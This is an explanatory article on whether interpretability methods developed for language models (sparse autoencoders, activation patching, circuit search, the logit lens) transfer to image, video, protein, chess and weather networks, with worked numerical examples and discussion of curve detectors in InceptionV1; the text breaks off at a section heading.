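# Do interpretability findings transfer between language, vision, science and game-playing networks?

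## What would it mean for an interpretability finding to transfer?

Interpretability is the machine-learning research that tries to explain what trained neural networks compute internally. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. Its developers can read every weight and still have little idea why it gives the answers it does. Interpretability researchers look for the intermediate quantities a network computes on the way to an answer, and for the steps that lead from one to the next.

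Most interpretability researchers now study language models, but the field's modern form began with image classifiers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to work from 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier and more complex patterns deeper in. The search for circuits, small parts of a network that a person can understand in isolation, started with Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. They spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in the image classifier InceptionV1. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across the picture and so combines nearby pixels first. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, extended the search to language models. They kept the idea of a circuit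 but reported that many details of the new architecture forced them to look for circuits rather differently.

That architecture, the transformer, is now also used for images, video, proteins, chess and weather. Interpretability researchers study these newer models with tools and hypotheses they developed on text. They don't yet know how much of what they learned from text still holds for the other models, partly because deciding what "holds" means is itself difficult.

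### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. For a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. Each layer then adds to every token's vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it.

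Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information from some tokens to others. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. If $h$ stands for the running vectors at the start of a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Since each part only adds, the final vector is the original token vector plus the output of every part in every layer. This makes transformers convenient to study, because a researcher can ask how much one part contributed to the answer, or subtract its contribution and see what happens.

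An attention head does two separable jobs. For token $i$ it computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$, which add up to one and fix how much it takes from each token $j$. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector for $i$ with a "key" vector for each $j$. The head then adds to token $i$ the sum

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j,$$

where the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what the head picks up from each $h_j$ and where in token $i$'s vector it puts it. An MLP has no sum over tokens. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its length. The function $\sigma$, in the original transformer, replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second matrix shrinks the result back to size. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons.

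### Pictures, proteins and chessboards as tokens

These formulas apply to any input that can be cut into pieces and written as vectors. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied them to images with the Vision Transformer, changing the language architecture as little as possible. The model cuts a picture of $H \times W$ pixels into squares $P$ pixels wide and treats each of the $N = HW/P^2$ patches as a token, so a 224 × 224 picture with 16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. It adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the picture, and computes its answer from that token's final vector. Two of the three model sizes use the same dimensions as BERT, a language model. Unlike a convolutional network, the Vision Transformer starts training with almost no built-in tendency to group neighbouring patches, and has to learn the layout of a picture from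 examples.

In video, a token can cover time as well as space. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) cuts clips into blocks two frames deep and 16 × 16 pixels across, with one token per block. Even a 32-frame clip comes to 3,136 tokens in *JEPAhead* (2026), a study of forecasting in urban traffic that uses a network of the same family.

Proteins look more like text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 standard kinds, and protein models such as Meta's ESM-2 usually give each amino acid one token, so their vocabulary has a couple of dozen entries, compared with tens of thousands for a language model. Genome models can do the same with the four letters of DNA. One of the best known, Evo 2, mixes attention with convolutional layers.

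*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, an engine that contains a 15-layer transformer. The transformer takes in one board position at a time as 64 tokens, one for each square. A given token always represents the same square, whereas a word can appear anywhere in a text. The outputs are also tied to particular squares, since the score for moving a piece from f3 to g5 is computed only from the final vectors of those two squares.

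A weather map is a grid of readings, such as temperature, pressure and wind, at several heights. Some forecasting networks cut it into patches, as if it were a photograph with dozens of colour channels. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a graph network and has no attention heads. Its closest equivalent to tokens is a set of points on a mesh around the globe, which receive the readings from the grid and exchange information along the mesh's edges.

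The networks also differ in which tokens can influence which, and in what they learn to predict.

| Network | Where a token can take information from | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Most language models | itself and earlier tokens | predict the next token |
| Vision Transformer | the whole picture | name what the picture shows |
| V-JEPA 2 | the whole clip | predict an internal description of hidden parts of the clip |
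| ESM-2 (proteins) | the whole chain | fill in hidden amino acids |
| p-IgGen (antibodies) | itself and earlier amino acids | predict the next amino acid |
| Leela (chess) | all 64 squares | learn from games the engine plays against itself |
| GraphCast (weather) | connected points on the mesh | forecast the weather six hours later |

Attention is causal when a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and bidirectional when it can draw on all of them. Networks trained on the same subject matter can differ in which kind they use. The antibody model p-IgGen uses causal attention, as chatbots do, while the protein model ESM-2 uses bidirectional attention. Some networks combine the two. Assran and colleagues trained a second network on top of V-JEPA 2 to control robot arms, and its tokens can draw on everything in the current and earlier frames but nothing in later ones.

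In a causal model, information flows one way, so researchers can describe what a part does in terms of before and after. An induction head finds an earlier match to the current text and copies what came next. A network that fills in blanks can use what is on either side, so a similar mechanism there need not rely on earlier text. The training task also matters, because a language model makes a prediction at every token, while the Vision Transformer gives one answer per picture, through the class token. Its training therefore doesn't directly constrain the final vectors of the 196 patches.

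### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a patch showing fur or a word being French. In InceptionV1, a feature can often be found in a single neuron, but Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neurons, attention heads and layers are all poor units for dividing up a network, because its computations do not divide along the same lines as its architecture.

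The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are directions in the space of a network's activations, the numbers inside it while it processes an input. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, in which only some concepts are directions, and substantial evidence against the strong version, in which every concept is. Some quantities, for example, seem to vary along a curved line or surface, called a manifold.

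A very small example shows what directions buy, and what they cost. Suppose a network's running vector has only two numbers in it, but the job calls for three features: dog, car and tree. Training could give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

dog = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), tree = (−0.5, −0.87).

A picture with a dog in it, at strength 2, produces the vector (2, 0). A feature's reading comes from multiplying the vector by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. Dog reads 2, while car and tree both read −1. If the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, the readings become 2 for dog and 0 for car and tree, which is correct. If the picture has both a dog and a car, each at strength 2, the vector is (1, 1.73) and both features read 1, half the correct value. If it also has a tree at strength 2, the three directions cancel to (0, 0) and all three features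 read 0.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. This does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues introduced the term for something they noticed in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Three features in two dimensions overlap heavily, but thousands of dimensions can fit an enormous number of directions at nearly right angles to one another, so any two interfere only slightly. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can come to have several meanings for other reasons.

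The simplest tool for finding features is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. In the two-number network, a probe for dogs could check whether the first number is large. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

A probe also requires the researcher to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not. It is a second, much smaller network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It first computes a strength for each entry and then rebuilds the vector:

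$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

which is the rebuilding error plus a charge for the strengths, with $\lambda$ setting the price. (A common variant drops the charge and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.) The hope is that each entry turns out to be one feature. An SAE that had found the dog, car and tree directions, and used them for both steps with no offsets, would turn (2, 0) into the strengths (2, 0, 0) and rebuild it perfectly. It would turn the dog-and-car vector into (1, 1, 0) and rebuild it at half its proper length, because the interference is already in the activations it starts from.

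Other methods intervene in the network and record what changes. Ablation removes or neutralises a component. Steering changes the output by adding, scaling or removing a feature, in the simplest case by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the feature's direction. Adding four units of the car direction to the dog vector (2, 0) gives (0, 3.46). The car reading is now 3, but the dog reading has fallen from 2 to 0, even though only the car direction was added. Steering a real network can likewise change features other than the intended one.

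Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a different input. Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on a chess puzzle and again on a slightly altered position, for example with a piece added or removed. They copied the vector for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the odds of the best move fell. A large drop means that square at that layer held information the network needed. Researchers use patching and ablation to test a proposed circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour.

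### Tools, findings and explanations

Transfer can mean three things. A tool transfers if it gives informative results on a new network. A finding transfers if the same feature or circuit is present in the new network. An explanation transfers if the feature or circuit is present for the same reason.

An interpretability method can transfer to a new network even when a feature it found and the explanation of that feature do not. For example, an SAE trained on a language model for computer code might find a feature that switches on at an opening bracket and stays on until the bracket closes. When the feature is ablated, the model stops closing its brackets. The explanation is that the model works left to right, so it has to carry information about the open bracket forward to the place where the closing one belongs. Now suppose an SAE trained by the same recipe on a network that forecasts rain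 reconstructs the activations well and finds a feature that switches on along storm fronts. Ablating that feature ruins the forecast there. The method has transferred, but the bracket feature has not, because weather data contains no brackets, and the explanation doesn't apply without the feature.

Suppose a protein model also has a feature that is active between two amino acids that bond with each other. It resembles the language model's bracket feature closely enough that a paper could fairly report that the finding had transferred, but it needs a different explanation. This protein model fills in blanks using the whole chain, so it doesn't have to carry anything forward. Perhaps the feature is active because such stretches have distinctive chemistry. The explanation from the language model would wrongly predict that the feature turns on even when the chain contains no second partner.

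A tool can also transfer in part, if it helps describe a new model but doesn't give reliable control over it. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, trained standard SAEs on p-IgGen and found features that match known regions of an antibody. Turning these features up did not reliably steer what the model generated. Another kind of SAE, which orders its features from general to specific, gave better steering, but its features were harder to interpret.

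It is hard to define when two networks contain the "same" component, and so when a finding about one holds in the other. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for the fifth head of layer 3 in one model to correspond to the fifth head of layer 3 in another. Trott proposes comparing components on five other grounds: what they do, how deep in the network they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other components, and what region of the space of weights they occupy. Trott tests timing and depth on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine training runs of each of four small language models of different sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in their random starting point. The heads appeared at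 nearly the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their depth varied considerably more. These comparisons identify heads by where they attend and don't test whether the models use them for the same purpose.

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) found a comparable split between two language models for code, trained by different companies. The study covered 58 constructs from the programming language Python and 57 from Rust, such as loops and import statements. For each construct, it measured the share of active neurons that became inactive when the same keyword appeared outside its role, for instance in a comment. The constructs ranked in a similar order in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust (1 would be an identical order), but the clearest signal came at layers 17 to 19 in one model and at layers 6 and 7 in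 the other. Two models are a small sample, and counting a neuron as simply on or off is crude. Still, the result is a useful baseline for comparisons between text models and other kinds of network. If the layers can differ this much between two code models, a layer-by-layer mismatch between a protein model and a language model is weak evidence against transfer.

### The universality hypothesis

The best-known statement of the idea that findings transfer is the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues put forward in 2020 as the last of three claims they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called their evidence anecdotal. A couple of simple features, including curve detectors, had recurred in several image classifiers, all of them convolutional networks, so the claim went far beyond the data. If it held in the strongest sense,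 they wrote, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and study those. They also allowed for intermediate cases, where "some lessons transfer between models but others need to be learned from scratch."

Later versions of the universality hypothesis are narrower. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) limits it to similar networks trained on similar data, so it does not imply that findings from language models will carry over to networks trained on proteins or weather. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where networks learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They judge the weak form better supported. Much of the evidence for the strong form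 comes from numerical scores of how similar two networks' representations are, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

It can be hard to tell whether universality holds even in a toy problem such as modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock (9 + 5 = 2). In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same sums had learned quite different circuits, which seemed to be a clear counterexample. *On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes this. In every architecture it covers, the networks use the same class of manifolds, and the circuits look unrelated only at a finer level of description. Any claim about whether two networks "do the same thing" therefore needs to specify the level at which they were compared.

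The hypothesis, as Olah and colleagues worded it, doesn't explain why the same features should form. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects evidence that networks with different starting points, sizes, architectures and training tasks can arrive at similar representations, sometimes even across vision and language. It suggests that what forms inside a trained network may mainly reflect the structure of its data. If that is right, a language model and a weather model should share features where text and weather share structure, and few elsewhere. Features or circuits that come from the architecture should instead be shared by networks with the same architecture. For example, any that attention produces should appear in all transformers, whatever their data, and be missing from GraphCast, which doesn't use attention.

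## Can the tools built for language models be used on other networks?

The usual interpretability tools only need access to a network's activations, so in principle they run on almost any network. But their designers relied on conveniences of text: it is easy to change one word in a sentence and leave the rest alone, a language model's next-word prediction comes from a single token, and anyone can name a feature that responds to French words. Photographs, proteins and chessboards lack some of these conveniences, so researchers have had to find substitutes.

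### Changing one thing in the input

Activation patching needs a second, corrupted input, which ideally removes the one thing under study and leaves everything else unchanged. If too much changes, most activations will differ between the two runs, and patching can't single out the ones that matter. Setting activations to zero doesn't need a corrupted input, but it can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

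With text, swapping one name is often enough to change the right answer. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a standard test of this kind. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the model has to supply the missing name, Lucas. Changing the second "Isaac" to "Lucas" would make Isaac the right answer while keeping the grammar and almost all the words the same.

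Substitutions in a protein sequence should preserve its chemistry. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how protein models fill in a hidden amino acid when a similar stretch appears twice in the chain, so the network can look up the answer in the other copy. To remove the repeat, they replaced every amino acid in that other copy with its most likely substitute according to BLOSUM62, a table that scores replacements by how likely they are in evolution. In one example, the copy with the blank reads RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG and the other reads KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG, so the blank lines up with a V. After the substitution, the second copy reads RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA. Every amino acid has changed, including the V, but each new one is chemically similar to the one it replaced.

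Pomerants and colleagues also tried harsher corruptions: the least likely substitutes, a shuffled copy and a copy made entirely of blanks. These hurt the network's predictions about as much as the likely substitutes did, but they generally produced larger circuits, which mostly contained the smaller ones found with the likely substitutes.

Photographs are harder, because no single patch holds the zebra and there is no fixed list of patches to pick a replacement from. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used photographs in which software had replaced the main object with plausible background. The corrupted version of a zebra on grass is just the grass. Since the background is the same in both runs, patching does not detect any part of the network that responds only to the background. Żukowska and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it keeps the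 circuit focused on the object. But if a network partly recognises zebras by the grass around them, a circuit found this way will leave out the parts that respond only to the grass.

Jenner and colleagues wanted to change chess positions in ways that matter for reasons a weak player would miss, so they used a much smaller chess network than Leela as the weak player to help choose the changes. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They kept a board only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the small network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. They also discarded boards that made the player's position much better, since a new, stronger move could explain the drop in Leela's probability. From the rest, they picked the board that changed the small network's move preferences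 least.

Jenner and colleagues had to alter Leela too. The network normally takes the current position and the previous seven as input, and inventing a believable false history is much harder than moving a pawn. They therefore trained it a little further, until it played equally well without the history.

This method doesn't require a person to know what matters in each position. But it favours abilities that the strong network has and the weak one lacks, so its results describe difficult positions rather than ordinary play.

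### Scoring a circuit

Once patching has suggested a circuit, researchers test whether it can do the job alone. They leave the circuit's components working normally and give all the others their activations from the corrupted input. The usual score is faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{\text{circuit score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{full score} - \text{corrupted score}}.$$

The full score is measured on the untouched network, and the corrupted score is measured on the same network with every component set to its corrupted activation. A circuit that does as well as the full network gets 1, and one that does no better than the corrupted network gets 0.

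Pomerants and colleagues use the log probability of the correct amino acid as the score. Suppose the full network gives the right answer a probability of 90%, which is a log probability of about −0.1. Corrupting everything lowers the probability to 1.7% (−4.1), and leaving only the circuit intact gives 50% (−0.7). Then

$$F = \frac{-0.7-(-4.1)}{-0.1-(-4.1)} = \frac{3.4}{4.0} = 0.85.$$

Pomerants and colleagues treat a circuit as sufficient when its faithfulness is above 85%. As the example shows, a circuit can pass that threshold even though the probability of the correct answer has dropped from 90% to 50%. Faithfulness can also exceed 100% if the components outside the circuit normally lower the correct answer's score.

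Żukowska and colleagues measure faithfulness differently, as the share of images that the circuit classifies correctly. An image still counts as correct when the network loses confidence, as long as no wrong class overtakes the right one. A score of 85% therefore means different things in the two studies, and circuit sizes in protein and image networks can only be compared roughly.

### Searching for a circuit

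A circuit can be a set of components or a set of edges, where an edge is the route by which one component's output reaches a later component through the residual stream. A thorough search tests edges one at a time. The researcher replaces what travels along an edge with its corrupted version, and removes the edge from the circuit if the network's answer barely changes. This procedure, called ACDC, comes from work on language models. Żukowska and colleagues call their version for images Vi-CD.

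The number of edges grows quickly, because every component sends its output to every later one. Vi-CD reduces this number by giving all the attention heads in a layer one shared input, though each head still has its own output. In a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of a standard base-model Vision Transformer, this cuts the edges leading into attention from 10,440 to 870, and the total from 11,611 to 2,041. Because the input is shared, the circuit can show that a layer's attention uses an earlier component's output, but not which head uses it.

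Even so, Vi-CD has to test every remaining edge at least once. Faster methods estimate the importance of all the edges together using gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes. These methods were also built for language models, and they did badly on images. For the Vision Transformer, the simplest gradient method did little better than removing edges at random. A refined version, which averages the gradients over several steps between the corrupted and original inputs, needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD to reach similar accuracy.

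The refined method did much better on proteins than on images. Pomerants and colleagues used it on two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, and reached 85% faithfulness with about 5% and 3% of the edges, respectively. The tasks and scores differ from those used for images, so it isn't clear whether images themselves are harder for the method.

Neither search finds exactly the same circuit each time. In ESM-3, 180 attention heads appeared in at least one of five runs, and 149 of them appeared in at least four. Of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in at least one run, 3,394 appeared in at least four. Claims about which heads belong to a circuit are therefore more reliable than claims about individual neurons. Two Vi-CD circuits for the same class of picture typically share 60% to 80% of their combined edges.

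### Reading an answer before the end

The logit lens shows what answer a network would give if its later layers added nothing. In most current language models, each layer rescales a copy of the running vector, processes the copy, and adds the result to the original. The running vector is rescaled only at the end, so a researcher can take it from any layer and pass it directly to the final output stage, which converts it into probabilities for the next token.

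This doesn't work on Leela, because Leela rescales the running vector itself, twice in every layer:

$$h' = \mathrm{Norm}(\alpha h + \mathrm{Attn}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{Norm}(\alpha h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')).$$

Here Norm gives the vector a standard average and spread, then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. The value of $\alpha$ is fixed at about 2.34. A vector taken after the fifth of Leela's 15 layers has not gone through the 20 rescalings in the later layers, but the output stage works on vectors that have been through all of them.

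Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, solved this by keeping only the later rescalings. They ran the vector through the remaining layers with the attention and MLP outputs set to zero. They kept the learned scales, and Norm recalculated the average and spread for the new vector. They dropped the learned constants to match the ordinary logit lens, but keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

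They also had to change where they read the answer. Each of Leela's move scores depends on two squares, so they passed all 64 squares through the output stage at every layer to get a probability for each legal move.

Chess offers a good test of whether these provisional answers are meaningful, because moves read from different layers can be played against each other. In a tournament, moves read straight from the input had an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 351. The rating rose at every layer, to 1,082 after 11 layers and 2,268 for the full network. Such a steady rise would be unlikely if the readout were mostly noise.

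An alternative is the tuned lens, which trains a small translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final answer. Sandmann and colleagues were studying puzzles in which a middle layer prefers the right move but the final answer is wrong. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to remove such disagreements.

The adjustments the logit lens needs depend on what a network outputs. ESM-3 and ESM-C already give a probability for each amino acid at a hidden token, so Pomerants and colleagues could use the logit lens much as they would on text. CLIP, a vision network trained to match pictures with captions, produces a vector rather than a list of probabilities. To get a provisional answer, a researcher compares that vector with the vectors for a set of candidate labels, such as "zebra" and "church", so the answer can only be one of those labels.

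### Naming features without words

An SAE produces thousands of features identified only by number. For text, researchers usually show a language model some passages that activate a feature and have the model write a label. This is harder with images, because a feature that is active on a photograph of a running dog might represent dogs, one breed of dog, or running.

Biologists have already catalogued many properties of amino acids, so a researcher can instead check whether a feature matches one of these. Pomerants and colleagues did this for neurons rather than SAE features. Their candidate concepts included each single amino acid, groups rated as interchangeable in BLOSUM62, chemical classes from the immunology database IMGT, and tendencies to form particular folded shapes. They calculated how well each neuron's activation separated the amino acids in a group from all the others, and assigned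 the neuron the concept that matched best. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and most neurons scored far above 0.5.

This makes the quality of every label measurable, but it can only find concepts on the list. Circularity is also a risk because Pomerants and colleagues used BLOSUM62 both to corrupt the inputs and to name the neurons. When they repeated the search with shuffled copies instead, they recovered 83% of the original neurons overall, and 73.5% of those with labels from BLOSUM62 or the other biological groupings. Most of the neurons with biological labels therefore don't depend on the choice of corruption, though some may.

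A third option is to use marks that people have made on the data. If annotators have drawn boxes around the cats in a set of photographs, a researcher can check whether a "cat" feature is active inside those boxes. Outlines of storms on weather maps could serve the same purpose. They are more precise than boxes, but an expert has to draw each one.

### Borrowing names from a language model

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid labelling visual features by reusing an SAE that was trained on a language model's activations for text and whose features already have labels.

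Their method, VISTA, builds on a common design for language models that accept pictures. A vision network turns the picture into tokens, and a small linear map, called the projector, converts these into vectors that the language model can take in alongside words. Kravets and colleagues trained only the projector. Normally its training rewards correct answers and descriptions. They added a penalty for picture tokens that the text SAE couldn't rebuild:

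$$\text{loss} = \text{error in the text} + \text{average of } \lVert \mathrm{SAE}(e) - e \rVert^2,$$

where $e$ is a picture token's running vector inside the language model. After this training, a patch that shows a dog should activate the text feature labelled "dog".

To test the labels, they took the three most active features for a picture at each layer and had another language model judge whether at least one label described something visible. With the vision network DINOv2 and Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B, the penalty roughly tripled the success rate. It mattered even more for Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Without the penalty, picture tokens came to resemble text in Gemma's last layers but never did in LLaMA.

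How often a feature was most active in the right part of the picture depended heavily on the vision network. Kravets and colleagues took features whose labels named an object in the picture, and checked whether the patch with the strongest activation was inside a box that annotators had drawn around the object. With Gemma-2-2B, the patch was inside the box 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and only 20% for CLIP, where the "cat" feature was often most active on a patch far from the cat.

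Kravets and colleagues attribute this to training. CLIP learns to match a whole picture with a caption, which does little to keep information about the cat in the patches that show the cat. DINOv2's training encourages the network to represent each patch's contents in that patch. This explanation is plausible, but comparing three ready-made networks doesn't isolate the cause. CLIP also did better with larger language models, though it remained well behind DINOv2.

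The features can also be used for steering. On 100 photographs, Kravets and colleagues removed or replaced an object by changing features only in its patches, and a language model scored the resulting descriptions from 0 to 2. VISTA with DINOv2 averaged 1.43 for removal and 1.46 for replacement, compared with 1.06 and 0.99 for the best methods that use SAEs trained on the vision network. Without the penalty, the same edits scored 0.22 and 0.06. Removal could still have side effects, as when removing a cat from a couch led to a description of a person sitting there instead.

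These results show that a linear map can be trained to translate pictures into a language model's existing features. They don't show that DINOv2 uses those features, because every measurement takes place inside the language model. VISTA can identify what the language model receives from a picture, but not how the vision network recognised the cat.

### Language models without attention

Some language models replace attention altogether, which makes it possible to change the architecture while keeping the data the same. The best-studied is Mamba, a state-space model. Instead of looking back at earlier tokens, it carries a state of fixed size from each token to the next. Simplified, each layer computes

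$$s_t = A_t\, s_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, s_t + D\, x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $s_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ what the layer writes into it, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out.

Mamba still has a residual stream, so patching whole layers works much as it does in a transformer. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched a 48-layer Mamba on the missing-name task, layers 0 and 39 stood out. ACDC and the gradient method both found circuits with few edges.

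Tracing how information moves between tokens took more thought, because only attention moves it in a transformer, but a Mamba layer has two routes, the state and a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. The convolution feeds the state, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could block both by corrupting the convolution's input. They blocked every layer and then restored one layer at a time until the model could do the task again. They always had to restore layer 39 but usually not layer 0, which suggests that layer 0 mostly processes each token separately. They also found that the convolution in layer 39 moves each name one token forward, but they don't know why.

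Other tools carry over with similar changes. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduces steering, tuned lens and probing results on recurrent language models, and adds a way to steer by changing the model's state instead of the residual stream. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) adapts activation patching to study how Mamba recalls facts, but reports that methods that patch particular attention paths transfer less easily.

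Features may transfer much less well than the tools. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba and transformers. The two had an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23. These figures depend on what counts as a match. If they are roughly right, two networks can have similar activations but use them quite differently.

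Patching results can also be hard to interpret in some transformers. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs (the experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that patching one layer can change which experts later layers use. It is then hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the patched information and how much from the change of experts.

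### Software for images and video

Much of this work uses adapted language-model software. The usual starting point is TransformerLens, a library for recording and editing a language model's activations. Pomerants and colleagues modified a copy of it for proteins. The closest equivalent for images is Prisma (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which keeps TransformerLens's naming conventions and supports more than 75 vision and video transformers. It includes ACDC, a logit lens and code for training SAEs, along with more than 80 trained SAEs and similar models, mostly for the vision networks CLIP and DINO.

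These SAEs use more features at once than those trained on text. An SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, typically uses between 12 and 74 features per token. For CLIP, Joseph and colleagues needed more than 500 per image patch to rebuild the activations about as well. When they limited the number to 64 or 128, some features still mixed several meanings.

One possible reason for the high count is that a patch covers more than a word does. CLIP divides a picture into about 50 patches, whereas GPT-2 can take in 1,024 tokens, about twenty times as many. Joseph and colleagues note that dividing 500 by twenty gives 25, which is within the range for text. But this assumes that a picture contains about as many features as 1,024 tokens of text, and there is no obvious reason why it should. They also suggest that training recipes developed for text may suit images badly, in which case the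 high count would come from the tool rather than from how CLIP represents pictures.

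## Do image networks share circuits with one another and with language models?

The curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges facing a particular way, is the best-known example of a feature that recurs across networks. It is also a good test of whether networks share circuits, because researchers know in detail how one network, InceptionV1, produces it.

### How InceptionV1 detects a curve

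InceptionV1's most-studied curve detectors are ten neurons in an early layer. Each responds most to curves at one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from it. Colour, brightness and texture make little difference. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues checked one of these neurons by sorting more than 800 images by hand. They estimated that full or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output, and attributed the rest to misfires and sorting errors, such as overlooked faint curves.

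The network builds curves over several layers, starting with neurons that detect a boundary between two colours. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that a horizontal line detector has positive weights from neurons that respond to horizontal boundaries, whatever the colours, and negative weights from neurons that respond to vertical ones. The network then combines lines into small curves, and small curves and lines into larger ones. The early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.

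The last step is the easiest to read from the weights. Each early curve detector connects to each of the ten later ones through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the picture. If the two neurons are tuned to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron responds most when the early detector is active all along an arc. If they are tuned to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, which may be why the ten later neurons no longer respond to curves facing the wrong way. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation a neuron is tuned to, so understanding one of the ten neurons largely explains the others.

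Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this account by building a network and setting its weights by hand. Its curve neurons responded much like InceptionV1's across a range of curve sizes and orientations, so the account has passed a harder test than most claims about circuits have.

The ten known curve detectors leave gaps between some orientations, and other neurons in the same layer respond to curves in two different orientations, which looks like superposition. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained an SAE on this layer, after other researchers had used SAEs successfully on language models. The SAE found features that match the known curve detectors and new ones that fill several of the gaps. It also split one double-curve neuron into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature, which Gorton suspected was an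 error in the SAE. A stronger penalty on feature activations during training weakened the double-curve feature and strengthened the single-curve ones, which fits that suspicion.

The original circuit diagrams therefore left out some curve detectors, because no single neuron represents them. The circuit may also be larger than the diagrams showed. InceptionV1 splits most of its layers into parallel branches with different grid sizes, and earlier work had placed the curve detectors in the 5 × 5 branch. Gorton found that curve features are concentrated there, but even the most concentrated feature in the layer has about a fifth of its positive weight in other branches. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples. It shows that hidden curve features exist, but doesn't measure how common hidden features are in the rest of the network.

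### Curves in other image networks

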